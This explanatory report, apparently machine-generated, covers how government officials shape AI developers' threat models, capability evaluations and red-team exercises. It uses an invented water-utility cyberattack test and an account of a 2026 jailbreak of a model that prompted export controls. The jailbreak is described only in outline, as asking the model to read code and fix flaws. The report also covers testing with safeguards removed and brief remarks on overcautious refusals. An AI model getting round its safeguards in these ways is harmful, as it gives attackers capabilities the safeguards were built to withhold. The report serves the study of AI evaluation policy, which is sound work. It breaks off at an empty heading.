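# Government Influence on AI Developers' Threat Scenarios and Red-Team Tests

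## How a dangerous-capability test is built and where officials enter it

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, or help a person do it. Typical subjects are cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Developers run these tests before releasing a model, and governments now run them too. In May 2026 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet available to the public.

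Officials also get involved before anyone runs the test. They may advise a developer on which attackers to worry about, supply details for an imagined attack, or decide what score counts as dangerous. Any of these choices can change the verdict on the same model, and someone who reads only the final score will not see the officials' influence.

Four agencies come up often in this field. CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, opened as the U.S. AI Safety Institute and took the longer acronym CAISSI in 2026. Its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year and UK AISI's is about eight times that, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of the US Energy Department responsible for nuclear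 weapons. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, judges under Executive Order 14409 whether a model has passed a classified threshold of cyber capability. US specialists also meet in a testing task force called TRAINS, which had members from more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

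### An invented test

A test has six steps: a threat model, a scenario, a task, elicitation, a threshold and a decision. Most appear under slightly different names in the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines for developers.

In a hypothetical test, a developer wants to know whether its new model would help a modestly skilled attacker break into a water utility's office network. This network holds email, staff files and billing; the pumps run on a separate one. The developer recruits 40 volunteers with about that level of skill and gives them all an isolated replica of such a network. Twenty work with the model and twenty with ordinary web search. Seven people in the model group (35%) get into the billing server, compared with three in the web-search group (15%). The uplift, which is how much better people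 do at a harmful task with the model than without it, is therefore 20 percentage points. The developer had decided beforehand to treat an uplift of 25 points as dangerous, so it releases the model.

These numbers are hypothetical, and a real test would need more people, because in a group of twenty each volunteer accounts for five percentage points of the result. But they provide a baseline for comparison when changing one thing at a time.

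### Threat model and scenario

A threat model is an account of who might cause harm with an AI system, how they would do it, and what the system would add. The U.S. AI Safety Institute called this a "threat profile" and asked that it cover the malicious task, the actor, how the actor would use the model, and how this would lead to harm. In the water-utility case, the actors are small-time extortionists who want to lock the billing files and demand money. They would use the model as a tutor whenever they got stuck.

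Officials can influence this step by naming the actor or the kind of harm. CAISI's instructions already do some of this. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. A developer that follows that list will write threat models on those subjects first.

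Suppose an official tells the developer that the people who break into utilities are experienced crews, so the developer recruits experienced volunteers instead. Sixteen of twenty now succeed with web search and seventeen with the model, and the uplift drops to five percentage points. The model could still be dangerous despite this result, because an experienced crew might use it to attack five utilities in the time it used to spend on one. A count of break-ins at a single network would miss that. The U.S. AI Safety Institute noted that one capability, such as finding software vulnerabilities automatically, can need separate profiles for a criminal group and for a state. Developers are often vague about which attacker they have in mind. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises industry thresholds that leave open whether the attacker is a novice or an expert,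 and warns that tests without experts can underestimate the risk.

The scenario is one concrete case from the threat model, with an actor, a goal, means and obstacles. Here the actor is a former help-desk worker with a laptop, a few hundred dollars and three days. The main obstacle is a login that requires a code from an employee's phone.

An official could lower or raise the measured uplift by prompting a change that would look like a simple improvement in realism. For example, the official might supply incident reports suggesting that utilities of this size often don't use the phone code. If the developer removes the code from the scenario, twelve volunteers might succeed with web search and fifteen with the model. More attackers get in than before in both groups, but the uplift falls to 15 points because fewer of them need help. The official might instead add an alarm that web-search users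 never get past. If six volunteers still succeed with the model, the uplift is 30 points, which puts the model over the threshold.

A test result holds for the scenario that produced it, so whoever writes the scenario determines much of the result. The same problem arises in planning for AI emergencies. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) describes a method that rates possible government capabilities against a library of crisis scenarios. According to its limitations section, the choice of scenario types fixes "the boundary of what can be found at all". Leaving the scenarios unweighted is not neutral either, the section adds, because types with more scenarios in the library then count for more. A developer with nine cyber scenarios and one biological scenario has made a judgement about priorities, even if nobody recorded it.

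### Task and elicitation

The developer cannot attack a real utility, so it needs a proxy task, a safer or unclassified task that stands in for the dangerous one, such as the replica network. A quiz on network security would be cheaper but worse. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warned that cheap initial benchmarks can suggest dangerous capabilities that more realistic tests fail to confirm. The usual compromise is to start with the cheap test and run the expensive one only if the score is worrying. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends this order, with closed teams of experts as the second stage, partly because they can work with sensitive details.

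An official can supply those details. A government inspector might hand over the layout of a real utility's network with the names removed. If the real network is much messier than the developer's replica, the model's textbook advice may fit it badly, and perhaps only five volunteers succeed with the model instead of seven, which lowers the uplift to ten points. An official could also push for speed and persuade the developer to stop at the quiz, on which the model scores 90%. That score would sound alarming but reveal almost nothing about the help-desk worker. For the result to be meaningful, the ability must carry over to the tools, permissions and surroundings of the real attack, a condition that *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) places on all dangerous-capability evaluations. For proxy tasks used to test safeguards, the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggested as a rule of thumb that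 the proxy be at least as easy as the real harm, so that failure at the proxy is some evidence of failure at the real task.

Elicitation means getting the model to perform at its best. Evaluators rewrite the prompts, build software that lets the model run commands and check the results, or train the model further on similar tasks. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that on certain tasks differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions. On this view, a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation describes only the model's performance in a particular test set-up.

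The developer first tested the model as customers would get it, with its refusals intact. An official can ask for a test with fewer restrictions, and CAISI frequently receives models with reduced or removed safeguards under its agreements with developers. If the volunteers used such a version, along with software that lets it act on the network directly, eleven of the twenty might succeed. The uplift would then double to 40 points, putting the model well over the threshold. A short-staffed agency could also lower the result by spending two days on a model that needed two months of testing and reporting a weak performance.

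The figure of 40 comes from a test with a better-equipped attacker than the one in the scenario, since a former help-desk worker could not strip out the safeguards or build that software. That makes the figure less relevant to the scenario, but it is still worth reporting because someone else may find a way to get more out of the model after release. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that if the new technique needs only ordinary access, many users gain the extra capability at once. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommended that evaluators get the best performance possible and then account for any gap between their resources and the attacker's. Reporting 20 and 40 side by side would do that.

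### Threshold and decision

The threshold is the test result at which a developer or government treats a model as dangerous. If an official persuades the developer to lower it from 25 points to 15, the model counts as dangerous on the original data. Some thresholds are defined in terms of the scenarios. One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), bases them on the extent to which a model would "uniquely enable" one of the developer's own threat scenarios. Anyone who helps shape those scenarios therefore also influences the threshold.

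The comparison group matters as much as the number. In the invented test, the volunteers without the model had web search. If they had last year's model instead, six of them might succeed, and the new model's uplift would be only five points. The U.S. AI Safety Institute included existing models among the alternatives developers should consider. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* objects to frameworks that compare new models with earlier AI systems and omit the human or non-AI baseline, because each small increase then looks acceptable while the total keeps rising. Both comparisons are legitimate. Comparing with earlier models shows how much this release adds to the risk, while comparing with a non-AI baseline shows how far AI as a whole has changed it. An official who insists on only one comparison therefore determines the result. The developer would need twenty more volunteers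 to run both.

A developer that cannot recruit volunteers can ask experts to estimate the uplift. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure in which experts consider benchmark tasks at about five levels of difficulty and judge how a model that can manage each level would change the risk. They first receive background material, including base rates and incident reports. Officials are an obvious source of this material. Experts who read only about three spectacular break-ins would probably give higher estimates than experts who also read about the failed attempts.

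After the test, the developer can release the model, add safeguards, restrict access or wait. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggested a margin of safety to allow for what attackers may learn later, with a wider margin for harms that are more severe or less certain. If an official asks for a margin of ten points, the developer treats its result of 20 as 30 and holds the model back. The official might instead accept the release if water utilities get the model a month early to look for security flaws in their own networks. CAISI has a part in the US administration's framework for testing advanced models before deployment, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), so such requests could come from within that process.

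### Evaluations and red-team exercises

A red-team exercise is an organised attempt to make a system fail or cause harm, in order to learn how that could happen. In the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft, evaluations measure what the model can do, and red-teaming checks whether an attacker could get past the safeguards. For the water utility, the evaluation would measure how much help the model can give without refusals or filters. The red team would try to get the same help from the finished product, with those safeguards in place.

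In practice, the term "red teaming" is used more loosely. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) applies it to outside experts' assessments of a model's capabilities as well as its risks, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that the field has no consensus on scope, structure or criteria. The distinction is still useful because a model can do badly on one kind of test and well on the other. For example, it may know a great deal about breaking into networks but refuse every request. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for such tests, therefore scores hazardous knowledge, resistance to attack and the harmfulness of answers separately, and rejects adding the scores together because their units have nothing in common.

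Officials can influence a red-team exercise through the choice of participants and the instructions they receive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists both among the factors that can significantly change the outcome, along with the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools. For example, an NSA specialist might get past the filters in an afternoon after the developer's contractors had failed for a week. The finding would then be that the safeguards failed, even though the product was the same.

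Neither finding settles how dangerous the model is. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes red-team exercises for stopping as soon as harmful content appears and rarely comparing the result with what people could do with conventional tools. A red team that gets the model to explain a break-in has shown that the refusals failed, but the help-desk worker might have found the same explanation by searching the web. A clean result is also weak evidence. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) holds that current tests are generally insufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

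### Capability and the conditions of harm

Burden (2024), a Cambridge researcher on AI evaluation, raises a more basic objection in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*. He calls the focus on "dangerous capabilities" a mistake because it confuses having an ability with behaving dangerously. He argues that writing malware is hardly a capability of its own, since it uses the same ordinary programming skill that protects networks. Most people could do serious harm but don't, because of social norms and incentives. Burden would have evaluators look for the circumstances and incentives that predictably lead to dangerous behaviour.

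For misuse, the comparison with law-abiding people works only in part, because the motive belongs to the person and the model's own inclinations matter mainly through its refusals. The rest of the argument holds, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute accepts much of it in its guidance. The Institute wrote that misuse risk depends on attackers' motives, resources and constraints and on society's defences as well as on the model, and that a model may help with only some of the tasks in the chain that leads to harm. With the same 20-point uplift, a successful break-in disrupts the water utility for a weekend if it keeps good backups, but without them the utility may lose months of billing records.

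A good threat model accounts for these conditions, so the first two steps deserve more attention than they usually get. A developer can hardly measure in its own laboratory how many people attempt such attacks, whether they choose water utilities, or how well the utilities defend themselves. Officials may know some of these things from investigations and incident reports. If the assumptions about them are wrong, even flawless work on the replica network will not reveal the error. In its draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute asked developers to record how they selected their threat profiles and why they judged the coverage adequate. For the water utility, the developer would have to record why the attacker is a novice, why the login needs a phone code, and who supplied each fact.

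## What counts as government influence: advice, agreements, mandates and pressure

Government influence here means an official act without which a developer's scenarios, tests or thresholds would have been different. In the water-utility example, an official's incident reports persuaded the developer to remove the phone code from the login. If the developer's staff had already decided to remove the code, their meetings with the official would not count as influence.

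An outsider can rarely make this comparison, because it requires the developer's drafts from before the meeting. It also gives odd results when either of two causes would have been enough. Suppose the developer's insurer asked for the same change on the same day as the official. The developer would have removed the code after either request alone, so on a literal reading, neither influenced the test. It makes more sense to count both requests as influences if the developer would have kept the code had it received neither.

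The definition must also be limited to acts that work through what officials tell a developer, require of it or lead it to expect. A government that raises electricity prices might leave a developer with less money for testing, but it would be strange to call that influence on threat scenarios.

### Oversight, regulation and capture

A government can oversee a test by checking it, or regulate testing by requiring it, without influencing the developer. An official who confirms the arithmetic in the water-utility results has overseen the test but has not influenced it. A law that requires every developer to run a cyber test influences a particular developer only if that developer would otherwise have run a different test or none.

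Oversight easily turns into influence. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of writing safety requirements. A principle might demand only that advanced AI systems be safe and secure, while a rule might make developers evaluate them under a particular protocol. Anyone can read the officials' influence in the text of a rule, but under a principle the developer picks the test and someone else has to judge whether it was good enough. The paper recommends starting mostly with principles and having regulators and third parties watch closely how developers apply them, partly because regulators have limited expertise. That is sensible in a young field, but it means overseers will exert a lot of influence through their comments. If a supervisor says that modestly skilled volunteers are the wrong choice and the developer recruits experts for the next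 model's test, the supervisor has changed the test without changing any published requirement.

Capture means that a government agency comes to serve a developer's interests, or the reverse. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused the developer Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to capture its regulators. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points to a different route, large donations to Trump or his projects from developers that were lobbying for exemptions. Neither the accusation nor the donations prove capture. Influence can also occur without capture. For example, an agency's nuclear specialist who corrects a false assumption in a scenario changes the test without making either side serve the other's interests. An agency that depends on a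 developer's goodwill might approve every scenario unchanged, which would be capture without any influence on the tests.

### Advice

The forms of influence can be roughly ranked by what a developer loses if it refuses. A developer that refuses advice faces no formal penalty. For example, the U.S. AI Safety Institute asked developers in its draft guidelines to write threat profiles, but no developer had to comply.

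Whether the draft influenced anyone is harder to establish. A large developer with existing written threat models could have read it, agreed and changed nothing. A small developer writing its first threat model might have copied the Institute's headings, in which case the draft would have determined which questions the company asked. Advice is more influential when the adviser has facts the developer cannot get elsewhere, as in NNSA's partnership with Anthropic on nuclear risk.

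Officials also give advice about particular models. When the Institute announced its first agreements with developers in 2024, it planned to work with its British counterpart to give them feedback on possible safety improvements, according to FedScoop, a news site on government technology. A developer can turn down such feedback too, but it knows that the same officials will test its next model.

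### Agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed those first agreements, which were announced in August 2024. Each company's memorandum of understanding gave the Institute access to its major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The Institute and the companies also planned joint research on evaluation. Sixteen companies had already made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration, but FedScoop noted that the new agreements went further because they let the government review the models.

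On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It said it had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan. A Commerce spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated memoranda (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*).

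CAISI has published some of the agreements' terms. It can evaluate models before release, often with reduced safeguards, and study them afterwards. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Evaluators from across government may take part, and they regularly give feedback through the interagency TRAINS Taskforce. The stated aims include voluntary product improvements and a clear understanding within government of international AI competition.

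The announcement omits most of what an outsider would need to judge the government's influence. It does not identify the models tested in CAISI's more than 40 evaluations or the threat scenarios the evaluators used. It gives no threshold for a dangerous result and does not specify what a developer must do about one. It does not specify whether feedback from TRAINS goes to the developers or only to CAISI. An outsider would also need to compare the old and new wording of the renegotiated agreements, but the announcement includes neither.

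By May 11, the Commerce Department had removed its page announcing the three new deals, and the link later led to CAISI's general website (Rozen, 2026, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*). Neither the department nor the White House immediately responded to questions about the removal. It may have been routine website maintenance, and it does not show that the terms of the deals had changed.

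The figure of 40 is a poor measure of influence because it counts the government's own tests. Suppose CAISI tried the water-utility scenario on a new model, found an uplift of 30 points and told the developer. CAISI would have influenced the developer's tests if the developer then added the scenario to them, but blocking only the prompts CAISI had used would improve the product without changing the developer's understanding of the threat. The renegotiation is better evidence that officials wanted influence, since they changed the terms to fit new political priorities. It is not publicly known whether any developer rewrote a scenario as a result.

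A developer can refuse an agreement or let it lapse, but it loses more by doing so than by ignoring advice. The Commerce Secretary has made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. A company that refused or left an agreement would lose its best chance to learn about an official concern before the government acted on it.

### Mandates

The clearest mandate is the European Union's AI Act, which places binding duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. According to Schuett and colleagues, these duties include evaluating the models, assessing and reducing the systemic risks, and reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. On its own, the duty to evaluate is closer to a principle than a rule, because a developer could evaluate many different things.

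Signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary. Developers that sign can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, while those that don't must show this another way. Every signatory must analyse four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber capability; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of human control over the model. Signatories must also write risk scenarios for each systemic risk they identify.

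How much the Code changes depends on what the developer was already testing. A developer that had tested only for weapons and cyberattacks now also needs threat models for manipulation and loss of control, which it might never have written without the Code. One that already covered all four may only have to reorganise its documents. The Code also lets developers decide much of what their threat models contain. For cyber offence, one signatory could write about a former help-desk worker and another about a foreign intelligence service, and their results might differ widely, as the example in the first section suggests.

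European officials choose the risks, but developers still write most of each scenario. Because the list of four risks is public, anyone can argue for adding a fifth. People outside the US agreements can't suggest such changes to CAISI's scenarios because they don't know what the scenarios are.

### Pressure and the June 2026 directive

Officials apply pressure when they use their power over something a developer needs, such as exports or contracts, to get a change that no existing rule requires. A phone call alone can be gentler than a mandate, but pressure ranks highest because, when it is strongest, the developer has no text to read in advance and may have only hours to respond.

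On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations for finding and fixing weaknesses in their own software. Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way of getting past its safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. Two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding on a June 11 call with White House officials, who encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

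The next day the administration demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes. Soon after 5 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter requiring government approval before any foreign national could use either model. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered foreign nationals in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the directive as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera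 and Nolan that the directive was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because Congress had not written the underlying powers with publicly accessible AI systems in mind.

#### The evidence and the two accounts

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern, and the government had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, in which a user asked the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which this technique exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and it found that other public models could discover them without a jailbreak. It added that the US government, UK AISI and private testers had helped test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch, and that none had found a universal jailbreak,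 meaning one that unlocks a wide range of cyber capabilities.

Sacks gave the administration's side on X the following day. In his account, which Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises, a partner trusted by both the government and Anthropic had reported the jailbreak. Officials asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix it or withdraw the model, and they reluctantly imposed the controls only after he refused. Sacks argued that a bypass giving people access to a cyberweapon had to be serious, especially as Anthropic itself had wanted Mythos regulated as one. His account is second-hand, since he had left his White House post in March and said this was what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government. However, Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports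 that a senior White House official told Politico something similar, saying that officials had begged the company for hours and used export controls as a last resort.

The two sides used different baselines. Anthropic compared the jailbroken Fable 5 with other models that anyone could use and found no uplift. Sacks compared it with Fable 5 as it was supposed to work, with its cyber capabilities blocked, and by that standard any way of reaching them was a failure. Anthropic's comparison is the better guide to how much harm this jailbreak could do. The officials' concern makes more sense if a small bypass might lead to a larger one, but they published no evidence that this one would.

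Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts sided with Anthropic in an open letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director. According to Bracy, they argued that its models were good but not uniquely good at finding flaws, and that the order had taken useful tools away from defenders. The first point fits Anthropic's argument about the jailbreak better than it fits the company's description of its product. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

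Officials may also have had reasons they did not give Anthropic. The news outlet Semafor cited a person familiar with the matter who said the White House suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. According to Herrera and Nolan, the Washington Post reported that the NSA had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If that is right, the Amazon finding may have affected the timing of the decision more than the decision itself. As in the case of the official and the insurer, the decision would then have had more than one sufficient cause.

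#### How access came back

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend. In a letter on June 26, Lutnick allowed it to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (quoted in Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). On June 30, 18 days after the order, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about any malicious activity, and to work on standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

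Anthropic also changed the product, working with the government to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests and blocks them. According to Anthropic, the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it blocks more harmless requests from programmers too. The company had repeated Amazon's experiment on other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. If these results are right, ordinary users had more harmless requests blocked to stop a technique that gave attackers nothing new. But these are the company's own results, and the company is also the source for the claim that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

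This change in access and safeguards falls outside the definition of influence on scenarios, tests or thresholds. The effect on testing came through Anthropic's next proposal, a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which it began to draft with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then requires and how easily others could obtain the technique. Anthropic presented the scale as a way for developers and governments to discuss jailbreaks in consistent terms. A score on it could become a threshold for withdrawing a model.

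The first criterion makes Anthropic's argument from June part of a standard. Amazon's finding would score low on it because weaker models could do the same. Its scores on the last two criteria are less clear. A plain request to repair code takes little effort and others could easily think of it, so the scale might still support officials who considered the jailbreak serious. The outcome will depend largely on how the partners combine the four scores.

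Anthropic also promised designated agencies earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the government's evaluators, and computing power for the government's tests. It described these commitments as partly new and partly a continuation of nearly two years of cooperation. The directive probably caused some of these commitments and sped up the rest.

Another developer, OpenAI, changed course without receiving an order. After a request from the administration, it released its model GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved customers, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported. A request is formally no stronger than advice, but OpenAI had good reason to take this one more seriously because the government had forced a competitor's best model offline two weeks earlier.

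### The Pentagon contract

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Defense Department when the directive arrived. In negotiations early in 2026, the Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted two exceptions, for controlling autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. When the talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", which barred its models from the military and from contractors' work for the Pentagon. The government had never applied the label to an American business, according to Herrera and Nolan. The Brennan Center dates the designation to February, while Wingrove and Metz date it to March.

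Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* reported that Hegseth had also announced a wider ban, barring companies that do business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. The newsletter considered this beyond his department's authority and noted that no Chinese AI company had faced an equivalent sanction. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge concluded that the designation was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, according to the Brennan Center. The dispute was still in court in September, when Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, wrote that many federal agencies continued to use Anthropic's models in some form.

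A presidential memorandum of June 6 addressed the same dispute. It lets the government end contracts with technology suppliers that repeatedly act against administration policy. It also bans the use of advanced AI for unauthorised or unlawful surveillance of US citizens, as Klare describes. This ban is similar to one of Anthropic's two exceptions but narrower. The Pentagon had asked only for lawful uses, while the company wanted to rule out mass surveillance even where the law allowed it.

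By the definition above, none of this is influence on testing. The two sides argued over what a customer may do with a model, and nothing in the reporting shows that Anthropic rewrote a scenario because of it. Sacks denied any connection between the dispute and the June directive. The dispute still matters for testing because it showed every other developer what it could lose by disagreeing with officials. It also concerned harm that a government might do with AI, which is awkward to include in a threat scenario when the government is both a customer and a tester.

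### Movement of staff

Agencies and developers also influence each other by hiring each other's staff. Few people have run dangerous-capability evaluations on the most advanced models, and many of them learned the work at a handful of companies. When one of them joins an agency, the agency gains skills it would struggle to develop alone. It may also pick up the company's habits, including which attackers it usually considers and what it counts as serious uplift. Similarly, an official who joins a developer can bring the agency's priorities along.

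In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI. Axios reported that he was pushed out after four days. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, cited a Washington Post report that officials removed him once the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The department's account in the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) did not give that reason. It said the department picked someone else while Burns was still going through the hiring process, and an official thanked him for his willingness to serve.

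Chris Fall, who had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, led CAISI instead. He resigned in July after three months, and the Commerce Department confirmed his departure to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was to run CAISI in the meantime.

It is reasonable to object to appointing someone from a company that the agency tests, since a director might be lenient with a former employer or unfair to its competitors. An agency can address much of that concern by keeping the director out of tests of that company's models. If the Post's account is right, though, the objection was specifically to Anthropic, during the Pentagon dispute, and other applicants from the company would have noticed. The effect on testing is probably indirect, because CAISI would have fewer experienced candidates and more turnover at the top, and developers would have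 to guess what the next director wanted. No public evidence connects either departure to a change in any scenario or threshold.

### A scenario that nobody asked to drop

The definition is hardest to apply when a developer drops a scenario because it expects officials to dislike it, although no official has asked it to. Suppose a developer plans to test whether its model would help a government agency track protesters across a city. Its head of policy remembers the Pentagon dispute and suggests postponing the test until next year. The developer runs its cyber and biological tests as planned, and its report does not mention surveillance.

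Officials had earlier punished another company with a designation after a disagreement that was partly about surveillance. If the developer would have kept this scenario without that designation, the designation influenced its tests, even though no official acted on the scenario or knew about it. The definition requires an official act and a difference in the result, but not that officials intended the difference or acted against the same company.

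Suppose instead that the head of policy had never heard of the Pentagon dispute and just assumed that governments dislike this kind of test. Then no government act caused the decision, which was the developer's own. The report has the same gap in both cases, but the distinction matters to anyone trying to close it. If fear of punishment caused the gap, officials can help by making clear that they will not punish a company for its scenarios. If the developer merely guessed, it can fix how it chooses scenarios without waiting for the government.

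Anyone who alleges this kind of influence should be able to name the official act behind it, because the distinction would become meaningless if every vague worry counted as a response to one. The Brennan Center comes close to naming one when it argues that the Pentagon dispute put the industry on notice. It also expects developers to fear legal and financial trouble if they release a model without the government's approval, even though testing under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary. This is a plausible judgement about what companies expect, but the Brennan Center gives no example of a developer that dropped a scenario.

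Such an example would be hard to find, because there would be no letter from an official and no deleted web page. The best evidence would be a dated list of the scenarios the developer considered and rejected, with a reason for each. But a company that feared officials would probably cite lack of time instead.

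## The argument that officials know what developers cannot

The usual argument for involving officials in a developer's tests is that they know things no company does. When Anthropic's work with NNSA became public in November 2024, Marina Favaro, who led national security policy at the company, credited the federal government with "unique expertise" for evaluating certain risks. Wendin Smith, an NNSA official, described her agency's knowledge similarly, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. Both were promoting their own project, so their statements add little evidence for the argument.

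The argument has four premises:

1. States hold facts that decide whether a model's output is dangerous.
2. Developers cannot judge the output without those facts.
3. Officials can pass on enough of the facts to be useful.
4. Tests improve as a result.

The argument fails if any one of its premises is false. For example, an agency might know exactly which answers are dangerous but have no legal way to tell the developer. The premises are also in tension, because the more closely a state guards a fact, the less likely a developer is to know it already, but the harder it is for officials to share it.

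### What states know

The claim that states hold decisive facts is most convincing for nuclear weapons. A model's confident answer to a question about weapon design could save a would-be builder years of work if every step is right, or waste years if one is wrong. Checking the answer may require data from a real weapons programme, which companies don't have. Governments also know something about what stopped earlier attempts, so they can judge whether the answer removes an important obstacle.

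Computer security is different, because anyone with a copy of a program can test whether an attack on it works. A developer needs no secret information to find out whether its model can break into a replica of a water utility's network. The developer does, however, know less about particular attackers and about systems that outsiders never see.

Some of those systems belong to the state. In June 2026 an anonymous US official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested the company's Mythos model on highly sensitive government systems, and that it had found some vulnerabilities within hours, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The test was part of Project Glasswing, an Anthropic initiative with large companies to secure critical software. No developer could have arranged it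 alone, because the government had to give access to its networks.

The result is hard to interpret from outside. Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the NSA, had told a hearing that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours. The anonymous official claimed only that the model had found flaws quickly, which did not mean it could exploit them as quickly. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. The difference between the two accounts matters because a model that finds flaws calls for different safeguards than one that breaks into systems.

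### What a developer can judge on its own

Even for nuclear weapons, a developer can do a fair amount of testing without access to secrets. Suppose its model gives 20 answers about weapon design, and the company's physicists reject 12 because they contradict published physics. The physicists cannot rank the other eight, but an NNSA specialist might recognise two as serious help and six as dead ends.

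Without the specialist, the developer can still treat all eight as dangerous and block the topic. This is safe, but as Anthropic points out, an overcautious system might refuse legitimate nuclear engineering coursework. Blocking the topic also leaves the developer unsure whether its model is more dangerous than the last one. So the claim that developers cannot judge the output is too strong for safeguards, since a developer can block answers without knowing which are dangerous. It is much closer to the truth for measuring uplift, where the developer has to know which answers would really help.

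A developer can also get security clearances for some of its own employees. When OpenAI agreed to supply its models to the US national laboratories, it said that researchers with security clearances would review selected uses in a programme on nuclear risk and advise on AI safety (Engadget, *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*). A cleared employee can compare a model's answers with classified facts but cannot explain to uncleared colleagues why an answer is dangerous, so the company must rely on a verdict that most of its staff can't check. This is better than relying on an agency's verdict only to the extent that the company trusts its own employee more.

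### The NNSA partnership

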